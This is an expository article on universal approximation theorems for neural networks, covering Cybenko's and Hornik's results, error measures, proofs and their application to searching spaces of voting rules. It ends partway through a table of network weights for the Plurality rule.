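# Universal approximation theorems and the search for decision rules with neural networks

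## What it means for neural networks to cover a space of decision rules

A universal approximation theorem usually shows that neural networks of a certain type can approximate every function in some wide class as closely as desired, if the networks can be as large as needed. George Cybenko published one of the first such theorems in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another that year. Researchers now also cite these theorems to justify using a network to search a whole space of decision rules. For instance, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, treat networks as universal function approximators and use them to explore the space of voting rules.

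### Rules and networks as functions

A decision rule is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. For example, an image classifier takes an image and returns a label. A voting rule takes a profile, which is the list of all voters' rankings, and returns a winner or a set of tied winners.

Treating a rule as a function means ignoring its procedure and looking only at which choice it makes in each situation. Under the Plurality rule, the alternative with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule with three alternatives, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. With only two alternatives, both rules pick the same winner in every election, so they are the same function. With three, they can give different results. If two voters rank a over b over c and a third ranks b over c over a, then a wins under Plurality by two first places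 to one, while under Borda a and b tie on 4 points each.

A neural network is also a function, but one with adjustable numbers in it. The simplest useful kind has one hidden layer, a row of computing units (neurons) between the input and the output. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, write it as

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j).$$

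The input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of numbers. Neuron $j$ multiplies each of them by a weight from its own list $\mathbf{w}_j$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies the activation function $\sigma$ to the total. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight $a_j$ and sums over all $m$ neurons, where $m$ is the width. Training changes the weights and biases but not $\sigma$. Common choices for $\sigma$ are the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Proofs often use the step function, which is 1 when $z \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The activation function has to be nonlinear, because otherwise the network could compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

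Take the rule "answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1", where each input is 0 or 1. A single step neuron cannot compute it, since such a neuron cuts the plane along one straight line and no line separates the two kinds of case. Two step neurons can:

$$\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5).$$

With no 1 among the inputs the result is 0 − 0, with one it is 1 − 0, and with two it is 1 − 1. The rule is therefore *representable* by a network of width two, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Deeper networks feed the results of one hidden layer into another. (Mukherjee and Talukdar count hidden layers only, so the formula above is a 1-layer network for them. Many other authors count the output too and call it a 2-layer network.)

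The formula takes and returns numbers, whereas an election takes rankings and returns winners. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore build the rule in three steps. An encoding $e$ turns the profile $P$ into a list of numbers, the network $f_w$ with weights $w$ computes an output from that list, and a decoding $d$ turns the output into a set of winners. The whole rule is $F_w(P) = d(f_w(e(P)))$. They encode each alternative as a "one-hot" list, so with three alternatives, a becomes (1,0,0), b becomes (0,1,0) and c becomes (0,0,1). Numbering the alternatives 0, 1, 2 and so on would be more direct, but it performed badly. With one-hot lists, a ranking of three alternatives takes 9 numbers, and a profile of three voters takes 27. For their largest elections, with up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives, the list has 3,773 entries.

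The network has one output per alternative. Hornischer and Terzopoulou use a sigmoid to map each output to a value between 0 and 1, and elect every alternative that scores above 0.5. This allows ties. It also allows elections without a winner, which they train the networks to avoid. If a rule must return exactly one choice, one can take the largest output instead. Classifiers often do this after applying softmax, which converts raw scores into probabilities (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

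Small errors in a network's scores need not change the decoded winners. Suppose the target score is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and the threshold is 0.5. If the network's scores are within 0.4 of the target at every profile, it always elects exactly the right winners.

The encoding also affects which rules a network can produce at all, because a network has to give the same output for any two situations that are encoded identically. A network may also treat situations differently where it should not, just because their encodings differ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives the example of one-hot lists with a fixed place for each voter. With such a list, the network's output may change when two voters swap ballots, which would violate anonymity, the axiom (a property demanded of a rule) that voters' names should not affect the result. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's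 architectures first averages the voters' encoded rankings, so it can compute only anonymous rules.

### Dense in which space, and by which measure

A family of functions is dense in a space if, for every function in the space and every tolerance, some member of the family lies within that tolerance of it. The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense among the real numbers, a standard example that *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) also gives. No fraction equals √2, but 14/10 is within 0.02 of it and 1414/1000 is within 0.001. For any smaller tolerance, some fraction is close enough, usually one with a larger denominator. Universal approximation means that the functions a type of network computes, taken over all sizes and weights, are dense in a stated space under a stated measure of error.

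Both of those statements are necessary. For example, if the distance between two numbers is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, no fraction comes within 0.5 of √2, so the rationals are not dense in the real numbers under this measure. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) therefore includes the measure of distance in its definition of density.

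Whether a network can approximate a function also depends on the set of inputs considered. A one-layer network with sigmoid neurons has bounded output because it adds up finitely many bounded terms. No matter how many neurons it has, it therefore cannot stay close to the function $f(x) = x$ on the whole number line, although it can on any bounded interval.

Most work on approximating functions uses one of two measures of error. The uniform error is the largest difference between two functions over all inputs. The average error is the difference averaged over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Hornik (1991) explains in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that the choice depends on the application. Uniform error suits cases where the network has to do well on all inputs at once, and average error suits cases where the inputs are random and average performance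 matters. He allows a power $p$ inside the average, with $p = 2$ corresponding to mean square error. A small uniform error implies a small average error, but the reverse does not hold, as a simple cut-off rule shows.

Suppose the input $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the target is 0 below zero and 1 above it, as in "accept if the score is positive". Sutherland approximates this target with continuous ramps that are 0 up to $x = 0$, rise in a straight line to 1 at $x = s$, and stay there. If all inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the average error of the ramp is $s/4$, which is 0.025 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.0025 for $s = 0.01$. Steeper ramps make this error arbitrarily small. The uniform error does not shrink, because just to the right of zero the ramp is still close to 0 while the target is already 1.

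Hornik uses the same target, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, to show that every continuous function has a uniform error of at least 1/2. Close to the jump, a continuous function stays near its value at zero on both sides, and no number is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1. Continuous functions can therefore approximate this rule under average error but not under uniform error. Networks of sigmoid neurons are continuous, so the limit applies to them at any width. A single step neuron can jump, so it matches the target perfectly.

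Average error also depends on where the inputs fall. If every input lies between 0 and 0.01, the ramp with $s = 0.1$ has an average error of 0.95, compared with 0.025 when the inputs were spread evenly.

### The staircase construction

In one dimension, one can write down an approximating network by hand. Mukherjee and Talukdar present the construction as one of the easiest universal approximation theorems to prove, though a somewhat inefficient one. Let $f$ be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose value changes by at most $C$ times the distance the input moves. For a tolerance $e$, the network uses $m$ step neurons, where $m$ is $C/e$ rounded up to a whole number.

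The neurons switch on at the evenly spaced points $t_0 = 0,\ t_1 = 1/m,\ t_2 = 2/m$ and so on. The first has output weight $f(0)$, and each later one has output weight $f(t_j) - f(t_{j-1})$, the change in the target since the previous point. For an input $x$, the active neurons are those with switching points at or below $x$. Their output weights add up to the value of $f$ at the last such point, because the intermediate values cancel. The network's graph is therefore a staircase that matches the target at the start of every step. Any input $x$ is at most $1/m$ from the start of its step, and over that distance the target changes by at most $C/m$, which is no more than $e$. The uniform error is therefore at most $e$.

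For $C = 2$ and $e = 0.1$ this takes 20 neurons, with switching points every 0.05 from 0 to 0.95. The function $f(x) = x^2$ meets the slope limit, since its slope on the interval reaches 2 only at the right-hand end. At $x = 0.62$ the first 13 neurons are active and the network returns $0.60^2 = 0.36$, while the true value is 0.3844. The error is largest at $x = 1$, where the network returns 0.9025 and the error is 0.0975, just inside the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would need 200 neurons.

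Spacing the steps evenly uses more of them than necessary where the target function is flat. Sutherland points out that a new step is needed only when the function has changed by more than the tolerance. Since $x^2$ rises by 1 in total, ten well-placed steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

This construction sets the weights directly from the values of $f$, so whoever builds the network must already know $f$, and no training takes place.

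### The smallest interesting space of voting rules

Voting rules form a different kind of space, with finitely many inputs and no slopes. Searching it with a neural network is appealing because it is so large. *Computational Social Choice 2023*, a set of lecture slides (Endriss, 2023), counts the rules that return a single winner. With 2 voters and 3 alternatives, each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A rule picks one of 3 winners for each profile independently, so there are $3^{36}$ rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. A computer that checked a billion rules a second would need almost five years to check them all.

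With one more voter, no computer could list every rule. Three voters and 3 alternatives give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles and $3^{216}$ single-winner rules, about 10¹⁰³. If ties are allowed, a rule can choose any of 7 sets of winners at each profile, which gives more than 10¹⁸² rules. Axioms shrink the space, but not to a manageable size. Anonymity requires a rule to ignore the order of the voters, which leaves 56 distinct profiles and $3^{56}$ single-winner rules, about 5 × 10²⁶.

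Most of these rules are absurd because their winners follow no pattern from one profile to the next. Plurality and Borda, each with a tie-breaking method, are two of the 10¹⁰³ rules.

Logic solvers can also search such a space. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, take the same case of 3 voters and 3 alternatives and describe an unknown rule by 648 true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of a profile with a possible winner. They add two axioms as logical constraints. The first is that an alternative ranked first by a majority must win, and the second is that no voter can ever gain by misreporting a ranking. A standard logic solver proves in much less than a second that no rule satisfies both. This proof covers all 10¹⁰³ rules, whereas a network's failure to find such a rule would not prove that none exists.

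The two measures of error carry over to this finite space. Suppose a network outputs the right winner at 215 of the 216 profiles. If all profiles are equally likely, it is right 99.5% of the time, so it is very close to the target rule by the average measure. The uniform measure, applied to the decoded choices, takes the largest error at any profile, so a single wrong winner puts the network as far from the target as a rule can be.

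### Existence, size and training

Finding a good rule with a network raises three separate questions: whether any network computes the rule or comes close to it, how large that network must be, and whether training finds it.

A density theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address how many hidden units a given accuracy requires. Bandeira and colleagues similarly note that the proof of Cybenko's theorem gives neither the weights nor the number of neurons. The staircase construction proves existence and also gives a sufficient width, but only for functions of one variable with a known limit on their slope.

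Whether training can find a rule is a separate question. The usual method, gradient descent, starts with some set of weights, measures the error on a set of examples, and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces that error. A rule is *learnable* if a stated training method finds it from a feasible amount of data and computation. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) and *Approximation Theory* (Bernstein, 2024) both divide this problem into optimization, which concerns whether the method finds weights that fit the examples, and generalization, which concerns whether those weights also do well on new inputs. Neither is guaranteed. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU neuron, so nobody expects an efficient method that works in every case.

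Hornik and colleagues were more optimistic about what density implies. They concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. This list is fair, but learning adequately and using enough hidden units are the whole difficulty in a search for decision rules.

Density is not unique to neural networks. Bernstein also lists polynomials, Fourier series (sums of waves) and the space of all Python programs as universal approximators, though people seldom use them for machine learning. He also considers training a network that builds its function out of narrow rectangular blocks, like the steps of the staircase. Training would raise a block at each example, and the usual penalty on large weights would suppress the blocks in between. The network would fit its examples but be wrong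 almost everywhere else, even though the same architecture, with other weights, can approximate the target as closely as one likes.

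## Cybenko's theorem on continuous functions and decision regions

Before 1989 nobody knew exactly which decision regions a network with one hidden layer can compute. Nils Nilsson had shown in 1965 that such a network can split any finite set of points into any two groups. George Cybenko had proved in 1988 that networks with two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function. Cybenko (1989) then proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that one hidden layer is enough, and extended the result to decision rules.

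### The theorem for continuous functions

Cybenko calls an activation function $\sigma$ sigmoidal if $\sigma(z)$ approaches 1 as $z \to \infty$ and 0 as $z \to -\infty$. It need not rise steadily in between. His Theorem 2 concerns the one-layer networks $F$ introduced above, where $\sigma$ is continuous and sigmoidal and the $n$ inputs each lie between 0 and 1, so that $\mathbf{x}$ is a point in the $n$-dimensional unit cube (a square when $n = 2$). For every continuous function $f$ on the cube and every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there are a width $m$ and weights such that $|F(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})| < \epsilon$ at every point of the cube. This means that these networks are dense in the continuous functions under uniform error. The result also applies to inputs from any other bounded range, since they can be rescaled to fit the cube.

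The theorem does not limit the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and the proof uses both freedoms. A neuron with a large weight switches on abruptly. The logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ goes from 0.01 to 0.99 as $z$ rises by about 9.2, so a neuron needs a weight of about 920 to make this change while its input moves by 0.01.

Andrey Kolmogorov had already proved that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can represent every continuous function exactly. But his construction needs different one-variable functions for different targets. Cybenko uses the same $\sigma$ in every neuron, and his networks approximate the target rather than represent it exactly.

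### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. The functions that one-layer networks with activation $\sigma$ compute, taken over all widths, form a linear space, because any multiple of such a function is another one, and putting two networks side by side gives the sum of their functions. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, notes that this already depends on unlimited width, since networks of one fixed width do not form such a space. Suppose that the space is not dense in the continuous functions.

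Two standard theorems turn this assumption into something concrete. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, if a linear space of functions is not dense, there is a continuous linear map from functions to numbers that is 0 on the whole space but not 0 everywhere. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such map on the continuous functions amounts to integrating against a finite signed measure, which is a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube. If the networks are not dense, some nonzero signed measure $\mu$ therefore satisfies

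$$\int \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)\,d\mu(\mathbf{x}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{w} \text{ and } b.$$

For example, with the activation function $\sigma(z) = z$ and one input, networks compute only straight lines. One such measure $\mu$ puts weight 1 at $x = 0$, weight −2 at $x = 1/2$ and weight 1 at $x = 1$. Integrating a function $f$ against $\mu$ gives $f(0) - 2f(1/2) + f(1)$, which is 0 for every straight line but 1/2 for $f(x) = x^2$. If a line stayed within $e$ of $x^2$ on all of $[0, 1]$, the two integrals could differ by at most $4e$, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 4. So $e$ is at least 1/8 for every straight line. The integral against $\mu$ is not 0 for every sigmoid neuron. A steep one that switches on at $x = 1/4$ is close to 0 at the first point and close to 1 at the other two, so its integral is close to −1.

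Cybenko calls $\sigma$ *discriminatory* if the zero measure is the only one against which every neuron integrates to 0. The argument so far proves his Theorem 1, that the networks are dense if $\sigma$ is continuous and discriminatory. We still have to prove Lemma 1, that every continuous sigmoidal function is discriminatory.

To prove the lemma, take a neuron and make it steeper by writing it as $\sigma(\lambda(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) + c)$ and letting $\lambda$ grow. Where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ is positive, the neuron's value approaches 1, and where it is negative, the value approaches 0. On the dividing surface, where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = 0$, the value stays at $\sigma(c)$. (In the unit square this surface is a straight line.) The integral against $\mu$ is 0 for every $\lambda$. The bounded convergence theorem allows one to exchange a limit and an integral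 when functions converge at each point and share a common bound, so the limiting function also integrates to 0:

$$\mu(H) + \sigma(c)\,\mu(\Pi) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the half-space on the positive side and $\Pi$ is the dividing surface. This holds for every $c$. Two values of $c$ with different $\sigma(c)$ then give $\mu(\Pi) = 0$, and hence $\mu(H) = 0$. Every half-space has measure zero.

For an ordinary measure the proof would end here, because a half-space can contain the entire cube. With a signed measure, positive and negative weight might cancel in every half-space. To rule this out, fix a vector $\mathbf{w}$. The strip between two parallel dividing surfaces is the difference of two half-spaces, so it has measure zero too. Any staircase function that is constant on each of finitely many parallel strips therefore integrates to 0. The waves $\cos(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$ and $\sin(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$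 vary only in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, and such staircases approximate them on the cube as closely as desired, so they also integrate to 0. This holds for every $\mathbf{w}$, so the Fourier transform of $\mu$, which is made up of these integrals, is 0 everywhere. Only the zero measure has this property, so $\mu$ is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

### The error in Lemma 1

The staircase step in the 1989 version was wrong. Cybenko claimed that staircases with finitely many steps come arbitrarily close, uniformly, to every bounded measurable function on the whole real line, but $\sin x$ is a counterexample. Such a staircase is eventually constant, while the sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so the uniform error is at least 1.

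Raymond Melton noticed the mistake in 1992 and sent a correct proof that the Fourier transform vanishes. Cybenko (1992), in *Correction Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits him and replaces the real line with a bounded interval that contains every value of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ on the cube. For $\mathbf{w} = (30, 40)$, these values run from 0 to 70, and a staircase with 7,000 steps of width 0.01 stays within 0.01 of the sine. The proof only needs staircases to approximate sines and cosines, which they can do on a bounded interval, even though they cannot approximate every bounded function there, such as one that jumps between 0 and 1 infinitely often near some point. The correction therefore fixes the proof of Theorem 2, which was true as stated.

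The mistake has reappeared since it was corrected. Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat the claim about the whole real line in their proof. Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, found the error again without citing the 1992 note, and suggested that it might not be easy to fix within the original approach. The repaired argument proves that a signed measure that is zero on every half-space has to be zero, which Wang raises as a question and suspects is false. Statisticians have known the corresponding fact about probability distributions since 1936.

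*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) presents a proof, checked by the program Isabelle, of a narrower theorem that covers continuous functions of one variable on an interval. The proof constructs the network instead of arguing by contradiction. The archive entry *Sigmoid Universal Approximation* contains the Isabelle code.

### From continuous functions to decision rules

A decision rule with finitely many choices divides the cube into regions, one for each choice, and jumps at the boundaries between them. Theorem 2 does not apply to such a rule directly, because the rule is not continuous. Cybenko's Theorem 3 deals with this case. Let $P_1, \dots, P_k$ be disjoint measurable regions that together fill the cube, and let $f(\mathbf{x}) = j$ whenever $\mathbf{x}$ lies in $P_j$. ("Measurable" means that the region has a well-defined volume. It may have holes or consist of many pieces.)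 Then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a one-layer network $F$ with a continuous sigmoidal activation and a set $D$ of volume at least $1 - \epsilon$ such that

$$|F(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ in } D.$$

If $\epsilon$ is at most 1/2, rounding the network's output to the nearest whole number gives the right choice everywhere in $D$.

The proof is short. By Lusin's theorem, the measurable function $f$ agrees with some continuous function $h$ on the cube outside a set of arbitrarily small volume. Theorem 2 gives a network within $\epsilon$ of $h$ everywhere, so the network is also within $\epsilon$ of $f$ wherever $h$ and $f$ agree.

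For a simple region, one can write $h$ explicitly. Take the disc with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.3 in the unit square, and let the rule be 1 ("accept") on the disc and 0 ("reject") outside it. Let $h$ be 1 on the disc, fall linearly to 0 over the next 0.01, and stay at 0 beyond that. Then $h$ differs from the rule only in a ring of width 0.01, whose area is $\pi(0.31^2 - 0.30^2)$, or about 0.019. A network within 0.02 of $h$ everywhere is therefore within 0.02 of the rule on about 98.1% of the square, as Theorem 3 requires for $\epsilon = 0.02$.

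No continuous network can do this on the whole square. The rule jumps at the rim, and as with the one-dimensional cut-off rule, a continuous score is off by at least 1/2 somewhere near the jump. The choices made by applying a cut-off to the scores can still all be correct, although Cybenko infers that a network always has to decide some points incorrectly. For example, take the rule "accept if $x_1 \ge 0.5$" and the single logistic neuron $\sigma(x_1 - 0.5)$. The neuron's score approximates the rule poorly, since it only ranges from about 0.38 to 0.62, but it is at least 1/2 exactly when $x_1 \ge 0.5$, so a cut-off at 1/2 gives the right choice everywhere.

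Numbering the choices can also cause errors near the boundaries between regions. If region 1 borders region 3, a continuous score that moves from 1 to 3 must pass through 2, so rounding gives choice 2 near the boundary, which is wrong on both sides. Giving each choice its own output, as in the voting networks described earlier, avoids this.

Cybenko proves a counterpart of Theorem 3 for discontinuous sigmoidal functions such as the step function. The underlying density result holds under average error instead of uniform error. Hornik and colleagues went further, treating measurable functions in general.

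### Where the errors fall

Theorem 3 bounds the volume of the errors but, as Cybenko remarks, does not guarantee their location. In the example of the disc, the errors need not lie near the rim. A network could also reject every point within 0.05 of the disc's centre and still satisfy Theorem 3 with $\epsilon = 0.02$. This hole covers about 0.008 of the square, which leaves 0.012 for the transitions at the rim and at the edge of the hole. By Theorem 2, such a network exists.

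Cybenko therefore gives a separate construction for a single closed region $D$, meaning one that includes its own boundary. Let $\Delta(\mathbf{x}, D)$ be the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to the nearest point of $D$, and define

$$f_\epsilon(\mathbf{x}) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\epsilon - \Delta(\mathbf{x}, D)}{\epsilon}\right\}.$$

This function is 1 on the region and falls to 0 at distance $\epsilon$ from it. The function is continuous, so by Theorem 2 some network stays within 1/2 of it everywhere. The network accepts a point if its score is at least 1/2. For the disc and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives the following results along a vertical line through the centre.

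| Point | Distance from the disc | $f_\epsilon$ | Network's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | between 0.5 and 1.5 | accept (correct) |
| (0.5, 0.795) | 0 | 1 | between 0.5 and 1.5 | accept (correct) |
| (0.5, 0.805) | 0.005 | 0.5 | between 0 and 1 | depends on the network |
| (0.5, 0.82) | 0.02 | 0 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | reject (correct) |

The network never rejects a point of the disc, so its only errors are wrong acceptances in the ring of width 0.01 outside the disc. Someone who prefers wrong rejections could apply the construction to a disc of radius 0.29, which moves the ring just inside the true rim.

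For a disc, one can build a suitable network by hand from 13 lines that touch the disc at evenly spaced points. Each line has a step neuron that is on when a point lies on the disc's side of the line, and the network accepts a point only if all 13 neurons are on. The accepted points form a 13-sided polygon around the disc. Its corners are 0.309 from the centre, so all errors lie within 0.009 of the disc. With 12 lines the corners would be at 0.311, just outside the ring. Logistic neurons also work if one moves the lines outward by 0.0005 and uses weights of about 10,000. This method works because the disc has no dents, whereas Cybenko's construction works for any closed region.

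A thin band helps less when the region's boundary is long. Suppose the region is the black squares of a checkerboard with 200 squares on each side, each 0.005 wide. Every white point is then less than 0.01 from a black one, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a network that accepts the entire board satisfies the guarantee, although it is wrong on half of the area. To limit the errors to about 2% of the area, as for the disc, the band has to be 200 times thinner.

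Like average error, the share of wrong decisions depends on which inputs occur. If no region receives more than ten times as many inputs as it would under an even spread, the disc network is wrong on at most 19% of inputs. If all the inputs fall within the ring, it may be wrong every time. This matters for rules such as a credit cut-off, where many applicants may score close to the cut-off.

The volume bound alone does not guarantee correct election results. There are finitely many profiles, so their encodings are isolated points in the cube with a total volume of zero, and a network could satisfy Theorem 3 while choosing the wrong winner in every election. The construction with a band does guarantee correct results. With the one-hot encoding described earlier, two different profiles differ in at least four entries, so the distance between them is at least 2. If $D$ is the set of profiles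 at which alternative a wins and $\epsilon = 1$, then no other profile lies in the band, and the network correctly decides whether a wins at every profile. One such network for each alternative gives the complete voting rule.

### Existence only

Like Hornik and colleagues, Cybenko states that he has proved only existence and leaves the number of neurons open. He asks which properties of the target function determine that number. He suspects "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will need "astronomical numbers of terms" (each term is one neuron).

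His reason was the curse of dimensionality: the volume a method has to cover grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of points spaced 0.01 apart. The grid needs about 100 points for one input and 10¹⁰ for five. Encoding an election with three voters and three alternatives takes 27 inputs, so a grid with the same spacing would need 10⁵⁴ points, although only 216 points in the 27-dimensional cube are profiles. Later work found that the number of neurons needed grows this fast for some broad classes of functions, but not for all.

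## Hornik's theorems on measurable functions, finite domains and activations

Cybenko's theorem on decision regions limits how much of the cube's volume is misclassified, but not how often errors occur if inputs cluster in a small part of the cube. In the same year, Hornik and colleagues proved a theorem that holds for any distribution of inputs and covers nearly every function anyone would want to approximate.

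### The 1989 theorem

Hornik and colleagues use *squashing functions* as activation functions. A squashing function never decreases, approaches 0 as $z \to -\infty$ and approaches 1 as $z \to \infty$. It may jump, so the step function qualifies, whereas Cybenko's Theorem 2 requires a continuous function. (Cybenko's functions may go down as well as up on their way from 0 to 1, so neither class contains the other.)

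According to their Theorem 2.4, one-layer networks with any squashing function and any number of inputs can uniformly approximate every continuous function on any compact set of inputs, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. For any probability distribution over the inputs, the networks can also approximate every measurable function in the sense that large errors are improbable. Measurable functions include all continuous functions and all the decision rules in Cybenko's Theorem 3. Non-measurable functions exist but do not come up in applications.

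To make "large errors are improbable" precise, Hornik and colleagues define the distance between two functions $f$ and $g$ under the distribution $\mu$ as

$$\rho_\mu(f,g) = \inf\{\epsilon > 0 : \mu\{\mathbf{x} : |f(\mathbf{x}) - g(\mathbf{x})| > \epsilon\} < \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\mu\{\dots\}$ is the probability that a random input meets the condition in the braces, and "inf" is the smallest such $\epsilon$ or, if there is none, the value that such $\epsilon$ approach from above. The distance limits both the size of the errors and the probability of a larger error. A distance below 0.01 means that the functions differ by more than 0.01 on fewer than 1% of inputs.

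The cut-off rule again jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the ramp rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = s$. On the ramp the error is $1 - x/s$, which exceeds $\epsilon$ when $x < s(1-\epsilon)$. If all inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely, this happens with probability $s(1-\epsilon)/2$. Setting this probability equal to $\epsilon$ gives a distance of $s/(2+s)$, which is about 0.048 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.005 for $s = 0.01$. As with average error, a steep enough ramp gets as close to the rule as desired.

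Unlike average error, this distance is barely affected by the size of rare errors. If a network is off by a million on 0.1% of inputs and exactly right on the rest, the distance is 0.001 but the average error is 1,000. The size of an error doesn't matter for a decision rule once the choice is wrong. If the target scores are 0 and 1 and the cut-off is 1/2, a network at a distance below 0.01 from the target makes the wrong choice on fewer than 1% of inputs.

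The theorem also applies when the inputs are unbounded. No network of sigmoid neurons stays close to $f(x) = x$ on the whole number line. But if $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, fewer than 0.01% of inputs lie outside the range from −4 to 4, so a network within 0.0001 of $f$ on that range is at most 0.0001 from $f$ in the distance the theorem uses.

The theorem provides a network for each distribution, but not one network that works for all of them. As with average error, the ramp with $s = 0.1$ does badly if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, because its distance from the cut-off rule is then about 0.91. Any continuous network has the same problem with this rule, because one can always concentrate the inputs close enough to the jump to make the distance large.

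Hornik and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with several outputs and several hidden layers, so it also covers voting networks with one output per alternative.

### A proof through cosines

The proof starts with a richer type of network, which can also multiply the outputs of its neurons together. The functions that these networks compute form an *algebra*, meaning that their sums, products and scalar multiples are functions of the same type. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, an algebra of continuous functions on a compact set is dense under uniform error if it meets two conditions. For any two different inputs, some function in the algebra must take different values at them, and for every input, some function in the algebra must be nonzero there. Networks with products meet both conditions for any nonconstant continuous activation function $\sigma$, since one can choose the weights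 so that two given inputs produce different values of $\sigma$.

Ordinary networks cannot multiply, so the products have to go. Hornik and colleagues take the cosine as the activation function and use a trigonometric identity to turn products into sums:

$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a-b).$$

Sums of cosines, each applied to a single weighted sum of the inputs, are therefore also dense. The last step is to approximate each cosine on a bounded interval by a staircase of steep squashing neurons, as in the corrected version of Cybenko's proof.

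For example, let the target be $\cos x_1 \cos x_2$ on the unit square. By the identity, this equals half of $\cos(x_1 + x_2)$ plus half of $\cos(x_1 - x_2)$. The weighted sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each cover a range of length 2, and the slope of a cosine is never more than 1. A staircase with steps of width 0.01 therefore needs 200 neurons to approximate each cosine with an error of at most 0.01. Two such staircases, each with its output weights halved, give a network of 400 step neurons that is within 0.01 of the target everywhere on the square.

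For measurable functions, the proof adds the fact that every measurable function has continuous functions arbitrarily close to it in the distance $\rho_\mu$.

The proof using cosines is more concrete than Cybenko's proof by contradiction, though Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, calls it "somewhat circuitous". It doesn't give a general count of neurons either, because the Stone–Weierstrass theorem does not limit how many cosines a given target needs.

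### Finite domains and lookup tables

Many spaces of decision rules have finitely many inputs, which makes the theorem much simpler. A continuous function can take any values at finitely many points, so jumps in the rule cause no difficulty, and some network has an error below 1/2 at every input. If the rule's scores are 0 and 1, a cut-off at 1/2 then gives exactly the right choices.

The choice of measure also matters less for density. Suppose all 216 profiles of three voters and three alternatives are equally likely, and a network is at a distance below 1/216 from a rule's scores. Then the profiles where its error exceeds 1/216 have a total probability below 1/216. Each profile has probability 1/216, so there are no such profiles. A network that picks the wrong winner at one profile can still count as close for a tolerance of 0.01, but density requires a close enough network for every tolerance,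 including those below 1/216.

On a finite domain, density therefore means only that for every table listing a choice for each situation, some network reproduces the table. Hornik and colleagues' Theorem 2.5 shows that a one-layer network needs at most $n$ neurons to fit any values at $n$ distinct inputs exactly. They prove it for squashing functions that reach 0 and 1, such as the step function, and note that the proof extends to all squashing functions with some tedious changes.

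The proof reuses the staircase construction. One chooses weights that give each input a different total, orders the inputs by total, and assigns each input a neuron that switches on just before its total. This works in any number of dimensions because such weights exist for any finite set of distinct inputs.

We can write down the weights for the 216 profiles. A ranking's one-digit code is the sum of two numbers, 0, 3 or 6 for a, b or c in first place and 0, 1 or 2 for a, b or c in second place. The ranking a over b over c gets 0 + 1 = 1, and the other five get 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. A profile's three-digit number is 100 times the first voter's code, plus 10 times the second voter's, plus the third voter's. If the first two voters rank a over b over c and the third ranks b over c over a, the number is 115. Each code is a weighted sum of the entries in a voter's one-hot list, so a single neuron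 can compute the three-digit number from the 27 inputs.

The network has 216 step neurons, one for each profile. For example, the neuron for profile 133 switches on when the profile number passes 132.5. Each alternative has its own output, whose weights are the changes in the alternative's score from one profile to the next. Here is part of the table for Plurality.

| Profile | First places | Winners | Output weights for a, b, c |
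|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | a, b, a | a | 0, 0, 0 |
| 133 | a, b, b | b | −1, 1, 0 |
| 135 | a, b, b | b | 0, 0, 0 |
| 136 | a, b, c | a, b, c | 1, 0, 1 |

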